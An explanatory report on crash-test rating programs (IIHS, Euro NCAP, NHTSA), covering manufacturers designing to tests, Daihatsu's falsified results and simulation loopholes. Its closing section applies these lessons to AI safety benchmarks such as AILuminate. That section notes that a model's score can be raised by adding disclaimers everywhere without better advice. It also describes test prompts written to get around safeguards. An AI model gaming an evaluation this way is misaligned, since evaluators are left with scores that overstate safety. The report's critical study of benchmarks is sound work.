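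The first official group was 13 midsize cars, all with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten were rated good overall, one acceptable and two marginal. Structure was rated good in eight cars and acceptable in the other five.

The most common problem, found in five cars, was airbags that protected the passenger's head inconsistently. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* names the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat as the two cars rated marginal. In both, the passenger dummy's head slid off the front airbag and hit the dashboard.

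The Mazda 6 earned a good rating despite having the most structural damage in the group. Its lower hinge pillar moved 9 inches on the passenger side, compared with 5 inches on the driver's side, but its belts and airbags worked well and the dummies showed no sign of likely injuries. The overall rating did not show this difference between the sides, which might matter to a passenger who sits differently from the dummy.

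Ten of these 13 cars were rated good, compared with one of the seven SUVs, but this doesn't show that the 2016 study led to the better results, because these were different kinds of cars and most were newer designs. Mueller had more specific evidence that manufacturers were responding to tests. Many of the midsize cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed to target the IIHS test and an oblique test that the government was considering. If she was right, manufacturers had responded before the IIHS test counted and before the government test existed.

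The incentive worked unevenly. In April 2018, IIHS published passenger-side results for seven more small SUVs, and five were rated good. CBS News' *Ford Escape safety rating "poor" for new crash tests* reports that the Mitsubishi Outlander Sport was rated marginal and the Ford Escape poor. The Escape's driver-side rating was acceptable, according to Digital Trends' *2018 Ford Escape crash test* (2018). Mueller explained in The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) that Ford had reinforced the driver's side for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side.

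Autoblog's *2018 Ford Escape crossover flunks passenger side crash test* (2018) reports that the upper hinge pillar moved 10 inches on the passenger's side and 5 on the driver's. That gap alone is no larger than the difference between the two Darts, but the conclusion is convincing because Ford had changed only the driver's side, and the unchanged side did worse.

IIHS also agreed to accept manufacturers' own passenger-side tests for cars with a good driver-side rating. The manufacturer sends in the data and video, IIHS staff assign the rating, and IIHS runs occasional audit crashes. This let more models compete for the award than IIHS could have tested itself. But IIHS offered this option for vehicles that manufacturers expected to earn at least an acceptable rating. Weak cars are therefore less likely to be included, and the published passenger-side ratings are probably somewhat better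 than those all cars on sale would earn.

### One truck with two cabs

Testers can change the version of the vehicle as well as the side that is struck. In 2015, after running the driver-side small overlap test on the Ford F-150 crew cab, which has four full doors, IIHS ran the same test on the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors. IIHS (2015) gives the grades for both.

| Small overlap test, 2015 Ford F-150 | Crew cab | Extended cab |
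|---|---|---|
| Structure | Good | Poor |
| Restraints and dummy movement | Good | Acceptable |
| Head and neck | Good | Good |
| Chest | Good | Good |
| Hip and thigh | Good | Acceptable |
| Lower leg and foot | Good | Acceptable |
| **Overall** | **Good** | **Marginal** |

The extended cab, which Ford calls the SuperCab, lacked the crew cab's extra steel. Its steering column moved back nearly 8 inches and stopped close to the dummy's chest. The dummy's head barely touched the airbag before sliding off and hitting the instrument panel. The head and chest readings were still good.

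NHTSA had tested the crew, extended and regular cabs, and all three earned five stars for front and side protection. A truck doesn't need extra steel at the corner to do well in NHTSA's full-width frontal test. The crew and extended cabs also had good moderate overlap ratings, based on test data from Ford. The other frontal tests therefore gave no reason to suspect a problem with the extended cab.

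Ford told Autoblog that the truck's development was well under way when IIHS introduced the test in 2012, and that the company dealt with the crew cab first because it made up 83 percent of the F-150's retail sales in 2015. Ford said it planned to add countermeasures to the extended and regular cabs for 2016, and that it wanted to be sure the changes didn't harm the truck's performance in other crash tests.

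Ford's explanation accounts for the order in which it did the work better than for why it didn't tell buyers. Buyers of the extended cab had no way of knowing that their version lacked the steel until IIHS crashed one. Many people were affected, since the extended cab alone outsold many of the passenger vehicles that IIHS rates. Ford's statement also claimed that, on the IIHS data, "both vehicles offer similar occupant protection levels". If Ford meant the crew and extended cabs, the structure grades contradict the claim. If it meant the extended and regular cabs, IIHS had no data to support the claim because it had never crashed the regular cab.

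IIHS normally tests the best-selling version, so manufacturers can easily predict which version needs the steel to score well. IIHS responded by planning to rate several versions of the other large pickups it tested that year.

### Comparing manufacturers

A program with enough of these results might be able to distinguish companies that build safe cars from those that design for the tests. Luu tried this with the small overlap ratings, comparing makes by how their models did when IIHS introduced each test. The analysis counts only models that came out before the test or around the same time, because later models could have been designed for it.

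The table shows a few of the 14 makes.

| Make | Driver side, models with no changes for the test | Passenger side |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo | All good | All good |
| BMW | 2 marginal | 5 good |
| Toyota | 1 acceptable, 4 marginal, 1 poor | Generally the same as the driver's side before repairs |
| Nissan | 2 acceptable, 5 poor | 2 good, 1 acceptable, 1 marginal |
| Ford | 1 marginal, 1 poor | 1 good, 2 poor |
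| Chevrolet | 1 acceptable, 2 marginal | 1 marginal |

Luu concludes that almost all manufacturers were optimizing for the benchmark rather than overall safety. The 2012 driver-side results only weakly support this, because a company that had never studied corner crashes would have failed in the same way as one that had deliberately ignored them. The claim that every make except Volvo did badly is also too strong, since two of five Honda models were good from the start.

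The passenger-side results are better evidence. After 2012 every manufacturer knew about small overlap crashes, and many had worked out how to protect a driver in them, so ignorance can't explain why a company would strengthen only the driver's side. Toyota's passenger side gained nothing from the work on the driver's side, because it scored what the driver's side had scored before that work. BMW had also done badly in 2012, but its later passenger-side results were good, so designing to the test was a choice.

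It is unclear how far this goes for any single make, because the samples are tiny. The Chevrolet result rests on one model. Even BMW's five good ratings out of five could come from a company whose cars earn a good rating only about 55 percent of the time, since such a company would get five in a row about once in 20 tries. Both of Ford's poor passenger-side results came from trucks that had also done badly on the driver's side and that Ford had not changed, so they reflect old, weak designs rather than repairs made to only one side.

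Missing data adds to the problem. Luu acknowledges that when a manufacturer changes a model, the public often sees only one score, from either before or after the change.

Luu also checked the ranking against death rates but found the rates too noisy to help. For example, the Volkswagen Golf had one of the highest rates of any 2014 model and one of the lowest of any 2017 model. IIHS's rates cover only drivers, so they don't measure deaths among passengers in cars with a weak right side.

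In 2021, IIHS published the first results of a harder side-impact test, for small SUVs. The only good rating went to the Mazda CX-5, one of the cars with a weaker right side in the 2016 study, while Volvo earned an acceptable rating. One result per make doesn't overturn Luu's ranking, but it is a good reason not to predict a company's next score from its reputation. Luu's comparison supports a general suspicion of narrow repairs much better than it supports a list of makes to buy or avoid.

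### Designing to the test and cheating on it

Cheating makes a score false even for the tested crash, but nothing in the RAV4 or F-150 cases was dishonest. IIHS crashed the same vehicles that customers could buy, and the ratings matched how those vehicles performed in that crash.

AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* reports that Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, admitted in April 2023 to falsifying side-crash results for four models, covering 88,000 vehicles. The tests were for legal approval, not consumer ratings. Daihatsu then appointed an outside committee led by Makoto Kaiami, a lawyer and former judge.

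The committee held 327 interviews with 147 people and collected questionnaires from 3,642 employees. In their summary, 貝阿彌, 仁科 and 中山 (2023), *調査報告書* ("Investigation Report"), its members counted 174 further acts of misconduct, the oldest from 1989. In 143 of them staff put false information in the documents, in 28 they altered the car or the test equipment, and in 3 they manipulated the original data. Some examples show the range:

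- In the April case, staff cut notches into the back of the plastic door trim so that it would break without sharp edges. The cars on sale didn't have the notches.
- For two cars, the airbags were supposed to fire when a sensor detected the crash. The control unit wasn't ready, so staff fired them with a timer.
- Two hybrid models needed a side crash into a pole on both sides. Daihatsu had no time or car for the driver's side, so an employee filed a passenger-side result as the driver's.
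- In a test of how well a car's front protects pedestrians, the impact speed was above the permitted range. Staff wrote down a lower speed to avoid having to explain it.

In the pole test case, Daihatsu's employee thought that safety was not at issue, but the Forester in the SUV study shows how risky it is to assume that the untested side will perform like the tested one. In the speed case, staff falsified the record to save themselves work, not to hide a weak car. The car had passed a test harsher than the rules required.

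Most of the cars seem to have been safe enough. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 64 affected models and reports that they met the performance standards in later checks, which an outside testing company reviewed. One design, sold under both Daihatsu and Toyota names, was a possible exception, because its doors might not unlock as the law requires after a side crash. Toyota had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, knowing whether a company cheated doesn't settle whether its cars are safe. Most of the Daihatsus with falsified tests met the standards, while the RAV4, whose results were not falsified, gave its front passenger poor protection in a common type of crash.

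The causes also differed. Toyota strengthened the side that earned the rating. At Daihatsu, the committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, in which certification came last and every earlier delay cut into the time for it. Crash tests destroy cars and few were available, so staff felt they had one chance and could not fail. From 2013 the same department ran many of the crash tests, wrote the reports and prepared the documents for the authorities, and nobody checked one against another. The committee found almost no sign that managers had ordered the falsification, but it held the executives primarily responsible because they had pushed for speed without guarding against the consequences.

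The two problems need different checks. Repeating the official crash on a car from a dealer would catch the notched door trim, because that car has no notches. It would not catch the RAV4, which would earn its good rating again, but a crash on the other side of the car would. Programs that accept manufacturers' own results are the most exposed to cheating, so IIHS's occasional audit crashes matter more than they may seem.

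### A changed test for software

Software, like steel, can fit a test too closely. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, whose software uses cameras, radar or both to try to recognize a person in the road and stop the car. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, but the effect on dark roads is negligible, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

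IIHS had already used the one-change method on pedestrian crash avoidance systems. In research for IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, it ran eight small SUVs through its standard daytime pedestrian test, but in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. It later began rating the systems at night.

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, then changed the pedestrian's clothes. In the standard test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue pants. They dressed an adult dummy in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The operator of an AI test suite might similarly reword a prompt without changing its meaning. The dummy crossed in front of three 2023 cars traveling at 25 mph, with no roadway lighting, 10 lux, or 20 lux. Zino (2025),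 in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, describes 20 lux as the federal recommendation. The cars used their low beams, except in some extra runs with high beams, an all-black dummy and no roadway lighting.

| 2023 model | IIHS night rating | Runs in which it hit the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | Superior | 2% |
| Honda CR-V | Advanced | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5 | Not rated | 88% |

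The Forester hit the dummy only once, which implies roughly 50 runs per car. The difference between the Forester and the other two cars is far too large to be chance. Braking software can be tested this many times because a braking test, unlike a crash test, doesn't destroy the car.

Reflective clothing didn't help consistently, and reflective strips made things worse. The CR-V and the CX-5 didn't slow at all for the dummy with the strips, although the CX-5 cut its speed by 30 percent for an all-black dummy under low beams without roadway lighting. Strips on moving joints help human drivers recognize a walking person, but Kidd said in Safety + Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says* that the strips had probably confounded the sensors. Testers therefore can't rely on their own sense of which variations are easy, since they might have skipped reflective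 gear on the assumption that it was an easy case.

The results don't prove that Honda designed its system to the IIHS test. The CR-V also failed to slow for the all-black dummy under low beams without roadway lighting, so unusual clothing wasn't its only problem. When Mazda designed the CX-5, IIHS had no night rating to design for. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software "too brittle" for the ways pedestrians look at night. Their tests can't show which, but the Forester's results show that a car on sale in 2023 could handle nearly all of these conditions.

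## Revising a crash-rating program over time

Kidd and Spivey's tests in the dark were research and did not count toward any rating, so a manufacturer could have ignored them with little consequence. Manufacturers have more reason to act when a program changes its tests or awards. But each change makes older ratings harder to compare with newer ones, and manufacturers need time to redesign their cars.

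### Four kinds of change

A program can tighten a test, add one, retire one, or change what a car needs to win an award.

| Change | Example | Comparison with older ratings | Work for manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a test | IIHS made its side barrier heavier and faster in 2021 | A "good" from before the change and one from after it come from different crashes | Often stronger structure, which may have to wait for a redesign |
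| Add a test | IIHS added the small overlap test in 2012 | Existing ratings keep their meaning, but older cars have no score in the new test | Also large if the test exposes a weak structure |
| Retire a test | IIHS dropped its first test of automatic braking for other vehicles in 2022 | New cars have no score to set beside those of older cars | None, but manufacturers lose a reason to keep up the protection |
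| Change the award | IIHS required better back-seat protection for its 2026 awards | Ratings in each test stay comparable, but the award has a new meaning | None for cars that already qualify |

A program can sometimes tighten a test without making old results useless. Until 2015, Euro NCAP's lower limit for chest compression in the average-size male dummy was 50 millimeters, which corresponds to a 50 percent risk of at least a serious injury. It then tightened the limit to 42 millimeters, a 25 percent risk, according to Ellway, Sandner and colleagues in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Anyone with the old readings could regrade an older car's chest protection by the new limit, which wouldn't be possible if the crash itself had changed.

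Retiring a test is safest when something else keeps manufacturers from letting safety performance decline. Euro NCAP dropped its 50 km/h full-width crash in 2026, after European regulation had made a similar crash test mandatory. IIHS, by contrast, stopped running its original braking test in 2022 and published the first results of a replacement in April 2024, so for about two years new models got no IIHS rating for braking behind other vehicles.

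### A harder side test

When IIHS introduced its side test in 2003, about one in five models earned a good rating. By 2021 almost all did, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021). The test had evidently been useful, since a 2011 study found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. But side impacts still accounted for 23 percent of passenger vehicle deaths in 2019. As with small overlap crashes, that share alone can't justify a harder test. IIHS had a better reason to introduce one, because people were still dying in side crashes at higher speeds than the original test used.

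IIHS raised the weight of the moving barrier from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds, close to that of a midsize SUV, and its speed from 31 to 37 mph. The extra weight alone would increase the energy by 27 percent, and the extra speed alone by 42 percent. Together they increase it by about 82 percent.

All 20 of the small SUVs that IIHS tested first had good ratings in the old side test. In the new one, only the Mazda CX-5 was rated good, while nine were acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. One reason is that the new barrier has a different face that bends around the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, as the fronts of SUVs and pickups did in IIHS's research crashes between vehicles. The doors can then push into the cabin even if the pillar holds. Only eight of the 20 kept a good grade for structure. The Chevrolet Equinox was one of them but still rated marginal overall because of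 the driver's chest readings and poor head protection in the back.

IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that midsize SUVs did better within the following year, though six were rated marginal. This doesn't show that manufacturers had responded, because these were different vehicles and a heavier vehicle has an advantage when a barrier of fixed weight hits it.

IIHS published the old and new ratings together until 2023, when the harder test replaced the old one in its award criteria. Manufacturers had more than a year before they could lose an award because of the change. Meanwhile, buyers could compare a 2021 model with an older one on the old scale and with its current rivals on the new one.

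### The back seat

The original moderate overlap test used one dummy, in the driver's seat, so it couldn't show how well a car protected people in the back. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that in vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted people in the back had a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than those in front. The back used to be safer because the main danger was the front of the cabin collapsing.

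This ratio can rise without the back seat getting worse. Suppose the risk of death in front falls from 10 to 5 per 1,000 crashes while the risk in the back stays at 7.3. The back seat goes from 27 percent safer than the front to 46 percent more dangerous. IIHS gives a similar explanation, that cabins stopped collapsing and manufacturers put airbags and better seat belts in the front but often not in the back. In a front seat, a tensioner tightens the belt as soon as the crash begins, and a force limiter then lets out some webbing to reduce the load on the chest. Fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back.

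IIHS kept the same speed, barrier and overlap, and added a second dummy behind the driver, representing a small woman or a 12-year-old child. Testers check the forces on its body, whether its head comes too close to the front seat, and whether it slides under the lap belt, which can injure the abdomen.

Of the first 15 small SUVs tested, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. Those nine fell from the best rating to the worst, although neither the cars nor the crash had changed, because IIHS had started measuring protection in the rear seat. The Ford Escape's good rating applies only to vehicles built after May 2022, when Ford adjusted the rear belts, so at least part of the problem could be fixed without redesigning the body. When IIHS changed its scoring in 2024, the Toyota RAV4's rating fell from acceptable to marginal.

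Several of these SUVs have since improved. The 2026 Top Safety Pick+ award requires good ratings in both updated tests, so the last column below follows from the winners listed by IIHS (2026) and in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*.

| Small SUV | Updated side test, 2021 | Updated moderate overlap test, 2022 | Both tests, 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda HR-V | Poor | Poor | Good |
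| Hyundai Tucson | Marginal | Poor | Good |
| Subaru Forester | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Poor | Good |

The Honda CR-V and the Nissan Rogue weren't among the IIHS winners in March 2026, but a vehicle can miss the list because of its headlights or because IIHS hasn't finished testing it.

### What the award requires in 2026

IIHS gives its award at two levels, with these requirements:

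| Test | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap front | Good | Good |
| Moderate overlap front, with the rear dummy | Good | Good |
| Side | Good | Good |
| Headlights, on every version sold | Acceptable or good | Acceptable or good |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Acceptable or good | Good |
| Automatic braking for other vehicles | Not required | Acceptable or good |

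IIHS counts only braking systems that are standard equipment. It tightens its requirements every year, and Emily Thomas of Consumer Reports says the changes usually come from data on real crashes.

The number of award winners depends on the rules as much as on the cars. *IIHS Top Safety Pick Winners Protect Back Seat Riders in 2025* (2025) counts 48 models, down from 71 at the same point in 2024. The drop reflects stricter rules rather than less safe cars. The 2026 rules are stricter again, yet 63 models had qualified by March, 45 of them for the higher award. This suggests manufacturers improved their cars, although IIHS may also have tested more of them.

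The Hyundai Palisade shows how stricter award criteria can affect a single model. It earned the lower award in late 2025, when an acceptable moderate overlap rating was still enough (IIHS, 2025). Hyundai changed the rear belt buckles in November 2025, and Palisades built after that qualify for the 2026 Top Safety Pick+. According to IIHS, those built earlier have an acceptable rating and no longer qualify for either award. No minivan, a vehicle people buy to carry children, had earned an award by March 2026, mostly because of back-seat protection.

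Manufacturers did well in the new braking test before any award depended on it. The test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Of the first 10 small SUVs, one was rated good and two acceptable, according to IIHS (2024). More than 77 percent of the 2026 models tested by March were rated acceptable or good. The two results aren't directly comparable because the second covers vehicles of every size.

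### Euro NCAP's timetable

Euro NCAP announces its revisions years ahead. Its November 2022 roadmap scheduled new tests for 2026, 2029 and 2032. The 2026 scheme scores a car out of 100 in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The weakest stage determines the star rating. This scheme replaced one from 2009 that used different categories, so cars rated five stars in 2025 and 2026 met different criteria.

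Some requirements rise over time. A car needs 7 points in 2026 and 2027, and 8 from 2028, to avoid a deduction for how well it accommodates child seats.

The new full-width crash is slower than the old one, at 35 km/h (22 mph). Slow crashes are common, and older people are much more likely to be injured in them. A belt stiff enough for a large man in a fast crash may be too stiff for a small, older woman in a slow one, so the test rewards belts and airbags that adapt.

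Testing every combination of occupant size and crash speed with real cars would be very expensive, so Euro NCAP adds two cheaper methods. One is a sled test, in which the car's body, with its seats, belts and airbags, goes through the deceleration of a crash without being crushed. In the other, the manufacturer simulates a sled test on a computer. For frontal crashes, each manufacturer provides two sled tests and three tests that are only simulated, with dummies representing a small woman, an average-size man and a large man.

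### How the simulation check works

A manufacturer has an obvious interest in a flattering simulation. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) sets out a procedure that checks the results without giving Euro NCAP access to the manufacturer's model:

1. The manufacturer shows that its computer model of the dummy behaves like the real one.
2. It submits all its simulations at least two weeks before the sled tests, including simulations of those same tests.
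3. Euro NCAP approves the data and issues a reference number, which must be visible on the sled in every video. This shows that the official sled tests came after the simulations.
4. Euro NCAP compares the simulated and measured results.

Euro NCAP compares the simulated and measured results in two ways. For certain sensors, such as those in the head and chest, a standard formula scores how closely the simulated curve matches the measured one. A perfect match scores 1, and the score must be above 0.5. Euro NCAP also checks each injury measure whose measured reading is at least half of its limit. It expresses the simulated and measured readings as percentages of that limit, and the two must be less than 30 percentage points apart.

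The second rule allows a large gap between simulation and test. For the average-size male dummy, chest compression has a limit of 42 millimeters and earns full points below 20. Suppose the sled test gives 31 millimeters and the simulation gives 19. The gap is 12 millimeters, or 29 percent of the limit, so the simulation passes if the curves match well enough. But Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) gives 19 millimeters all the points for the chest and 31 millimeters only 40 percent. If the simulation is wrong by the same amount in the three cases that have no physical test, the car gets far more credit than it deserves.

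Euro NCAP is much stricter about manufacturers' predictions of the readings in its full-scale crashes. It uses a prediction only if the prediction is close to the measured value, within about 2 millimeters for the chest of the average-size male dummy.

Klug, Ressi and colleagues, in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, explain why the simulation thresholds are so loose. The thresholds had to be high enough for people to trust the results, but manufacturers also had to be able to meet them with reasonable effort, and sled test results vary. In two European pilots, the acceleration curves scored above 0.6, except for two on one car's passenger side that scored above 0.5. The threshold is therefore close to the lowest of these scores. Associations of carmakers and suppliers helped pay for the pilots, and engineers from Jaguar Land Rover and Nissan helped write the paper. The industry's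 help was probably necessary, but it is also a reason to expect thresholds that the industry can meet.

The simulations predicted lower-leg injuries poorly in all the pilots. Euro NCAP has left those readings out of the virtual scoring for now and awards the points by default, unless a dummy's shin readings exceed the limit in a physical test.

### What failing costs

If a simulation misses the thresholds, the manufacturer can try to show that the physical test differed from what it had simulated. Euro NCAP may then allow another run with the same model of the car, in which the manufacturer can adjust only the dummy's position, the shape of the seat under it, the belt's position and the deceleration.

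If the frontal simulations still fail, Euro NCAP scores only the sled tests. The simulated cases are worth 5 of the 100 crash-protection points, so a car can lose up to 5. It may then lose a star if crash protection is its weakest stage and its score is close to a threshold.

Klug and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers can tune a model to the two cases in the frontal check, because they know in advance which ones Euro NCAP will use. The researchers expect Euro NCAP to choose the cases at random by 2029.

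Euro NCAP already uses simulations to score far-side crashes, in which the driver sits on the side away from the impact and is thrown across the car. Under its *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer submits eight simulations: a main barrier crash, a main pole crash, and six variations with a different angle or seat height. Euro NCAP then checks the simulations by picking two of the eight cases for physical tests. One must be a main case and the other a variation, and one must be a barrier crash and the other a pole crash, which leaves six possible pairs. If the check fails, the car loses the 4 points for the variations, and physical tests decide the other 4.

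Even with random checks, a manufacturer can score higher on average by cheating. Suppose a car does badly in one variation, which costs it 2 of the 4 points, and the manufacturer submits a false simulation for that case. Each variation appears in only one of the six pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, the chance of a physical test exposing it is one in six. The manufacturer gets 4 points five times out of six and none the other time, for an average of 3.3, while an honest manufacturer gets 2. Other safeguards therefore matter more. The rules require the same car model in all eight simulations, so falsifying one result means deliberately breaking them, though the Daihatsu case shows that some employees do break rules. A physical test is also still possible whenever Euro NCAP doubts a result.

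Euro NCAP also wants to make its other tests less predictable. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, told reporters that manufacturers optimize for fixed test points because "you get paid to deliver five stars". Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that testers can now choose any condition within a set range when they test crash-avoidance systems, and that van Ratingen wants to extend this to crash protection. This makes it riskier for manufacturers to improve a car only at specific test points. But if testers choose different conditions for different cars, one car may score worse because it got a harder test.

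### The slower American program

In 2015, NHTSA proposed adding an oblique frontal crash to its star ratings. Bean and colleagues had found this kind of angled impact in many of the deaths they studied. More than a decade later, the test is still only planned, as one of the intended additions in NHTSA's roadmap for 2024 to 2033. The proposal may have had some effect anyway, since Mueller thought in 2017 that some manufacturers had designed passenger airbags with this crash in mind.

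NHTSA's more recent changes are smaller and also late. In November 2024 it added an assessment of how well a car's front protects pedestrians. In December it added four driver-assistance technologies: blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians. Both changes were due to take effect with model year 2026, but in September 2025 NHTSA postponed them to model year 2027. Some 2027 models went on sale in 2026, so on that schedule the changes are only now taking effect.

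NHTSA delayed its rating updates by a year after a group representing nearly all major automakers complained that it hadn't published its test procedures for pedestrian protection (Shepardson 2025, *NHTSA Delays New Car Rating Updates for One Year at Industry Request*). Manufacturers said they needed more time to redesign their vehicles (CBT News). Their complaint was fair, because engineers can't design a hood to meet a test without knowing how the test is run. NHTSA also wanted time to finish its own trial runs on 2025 models (Sidley, *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*). But NHTSA was responsible for the missing procedures, and their absence explains a one-year delay but not a decade-long one.

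### Waiting for a female dummy

In its first ratings, in 1997, Euro NCAP accounted for small women only by adjusting how testers judged knee impacts. In January 2015 it began crashing cars with a small female dummy, which represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of women. Euro NCAP set this dummy's threshold for full chest points by scaling down the male dummy's from 22 to 18 millimeters.

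Euro NCAP's 2026 frontal tests still have no dummy representing an average-size woman. In the full-scale crashes, the dummy for an average-size man is a THOR, a newer and more detailed model, while the dummy for a small woman is still the older Hybrid III. NHTSA's roadmap also specifies the male THOR for its oblique crash test. The US Department of Transportation did not present a design for a small female THOR until November 2025.

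New crash-test dummies take a long time to develop. The international WorldSID project began work on an average-size male dummy for side crashes in the late 1990s and finished the design in 2004, but the dummy didn't enter Euro NCAP's tests until 2015. Even then it had a flaw. If its arm lines up with the top rib, the rib's compression can double from 20 to 40 millimeters, which corresponds to an increase in estimated injury risk from 0 to 50 percent. Some manufacturers responded by designing restraints that lift the dummy's arm out of the way, which makes the score more consistent but may not help a person. Technical difficulty explains much of the wait for a better female dummy, but not why the average-size man came first each time.

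### How often to revise

Manufacturers have good reasons to want stable tests. A car takes years to design, and if the test changes halfway through, engineers may have to redo finished work. A new test can also be wrong. Euro NCAP began scoring far-side protection in 2020 partly on the dummy's chest readings, then learned that the ribs were too sensitive to the direction of the load. By 2026 it scored only how far the head travels and used the other readings to cap the score. IIHS needed two years to correct its scoring of rear belts. A manufacturer that had designed for the original version of either test might have wasted some effort.

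The case for updating tests is stronger. All the small SUVs in IIHS's updated 2021 and 2022 tests had earned good ratings in the old versions. In the new tests, some protected people much worse than others. As in 2012, at least one car already on sale earned a good rating each time, so a good rating was achievable. Still, some manufacturers might have needed more than a year to catch up, particularly if they had to strengthen the structure.

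A program can avoid many of the drawbacks of a revision by introducing changes gradually. Euro NCAP collected far-side simulations for two years before scoring them, so it could find problems without affecting anyone's rating. It is now doing the same with simulations that model human bodies instead of dummies, and it plans to score them from 2029. IIHS published its old and new side ratings together. For its basic award, it required an acceptable back-seat rating at first and a good one later.

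A published schedule helps manufacturers only if the program keeps to it. NHTSA and Euro NCAP both have ten-year roadmaps, but NHTSA set a start date for its pedestrian assessment before publishing the procedures. Revising tests every few years seems better than keeping the same ones for decades, as long as the program tries out each change and publishes the full procedure before the change counts toward ratings.

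## Judging the scores of shared AI safety test suites

When the testing organization MLCommons launched its safety test suite, AILuminate, in December 2024, its founder, Peter Mattson, said that AI models need industry-standard testing "just like other complex technologies like cars or planes" (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). The history of crash tests suggests checking how the operator arrives at a suite's score, and whether a model would score similarly on items its developer hasn't seen, before relying on that score.

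### The suites in use

AILuminate, developed by MLCommons, is the closest thing to a crash-rating program for AI models. MLCommons is a nonprofit with members from companies and universities, and it grew out of a project for measuring how fast computers run AI programs. It tried out a prototype of AILuminate, version 0.5, in 2024 and replaced it with version 1.0 at launch. MLCommons now also labels drafts of newer tests 0.5, so a score from the old prototype is easy to mistake for one from a current draft.

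By mid-2026 the suite had grown into several tests, including safety tests in English, French and Chinese and a draft test of how models respond to prompts written to get around their safeguards (MLCommons). According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the tests contain 59,624 prompts in total, and MLCommons has run them on 109 models. Tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering, are still in development.

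HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five published tests, covering social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between being helpful and being harmless. It reports a mean score between 0 and 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and warns that the tests may no longer separate the leading models. This looks like the saturation that IIHS saw in its moderate overlap test. However, the scores look close partly because of how they are presented. A model at 0.90 is five times as far from a perfect score as a model at 0.98, which might matter a great deal to a company with millions of users.

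Other groups share tools instead of a rating. The UK AI Security Institute and Canada's Vector Institute developed Inspect Evals, which Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* describes as an open-source platform for standardizing safety evaluations. Two laboratories can use it to run the same test in the same way, but someone still has to choose the tests and publish comparable scores. Developers rarely do this. Stanford HAI notes that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, which measure what a model can do, but their reporting on safety and responsibility tests is sparse.

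### AILuminate's rules and items

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. Another five are nonviolent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate, and intellectual property. In the last two, sexual content and specialized advice, the context determines whether a response is harmful.

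A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. Some of its rules are debatable, as some of IIHS's cutoffs are. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, raters check whether the response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. This means wrong advice can pass if it has a disclaimer, and correct advice can fail if it lacks one. The rule is understandable because checking a thousand medical and legal answers for accuracy would be very expensive, but it lets developers raise a model's score by having it add a disclaimer to everything, without improving its advice.

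Each item is a single prompt, and MLCommons scores the model's single response. Half of the 24,000 English prompts are a practice set for developers, and the other half are the official set, which MLCommons keeps hidden and uses for grades. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user who asks openly, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and gives a misleading reason for asking. None imitate an expert attacker who adapts to the model's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues say such an attacker would get many more unsafe responses.

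Three outside suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, at most 750 in total, across four languages. IIHS had files on real crashes, but these prompts did not come from real malicious users, so the suppliers had to imagine what such people would write.

MLCommons has published only 1,200 prompts, a tenth of the practice set, though it often calls the set public. Developers can get the rest on request. They can also run a practice test online with the official judge, but MLCommons doesn't let them publish the result under its name. After an official test, a developer receives the grade report but never learns which prompts its model failed.

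### The judge

AILuminate's judge is a group of AI models whose outputs MLCommons combines into one verdict on each response. MLCommons used several models because a judge built on one company's model might favor that company's products. To train the judge, MLCommons collected several AI systems' responses to practice prompts, had three people label each response, and used the majority label.

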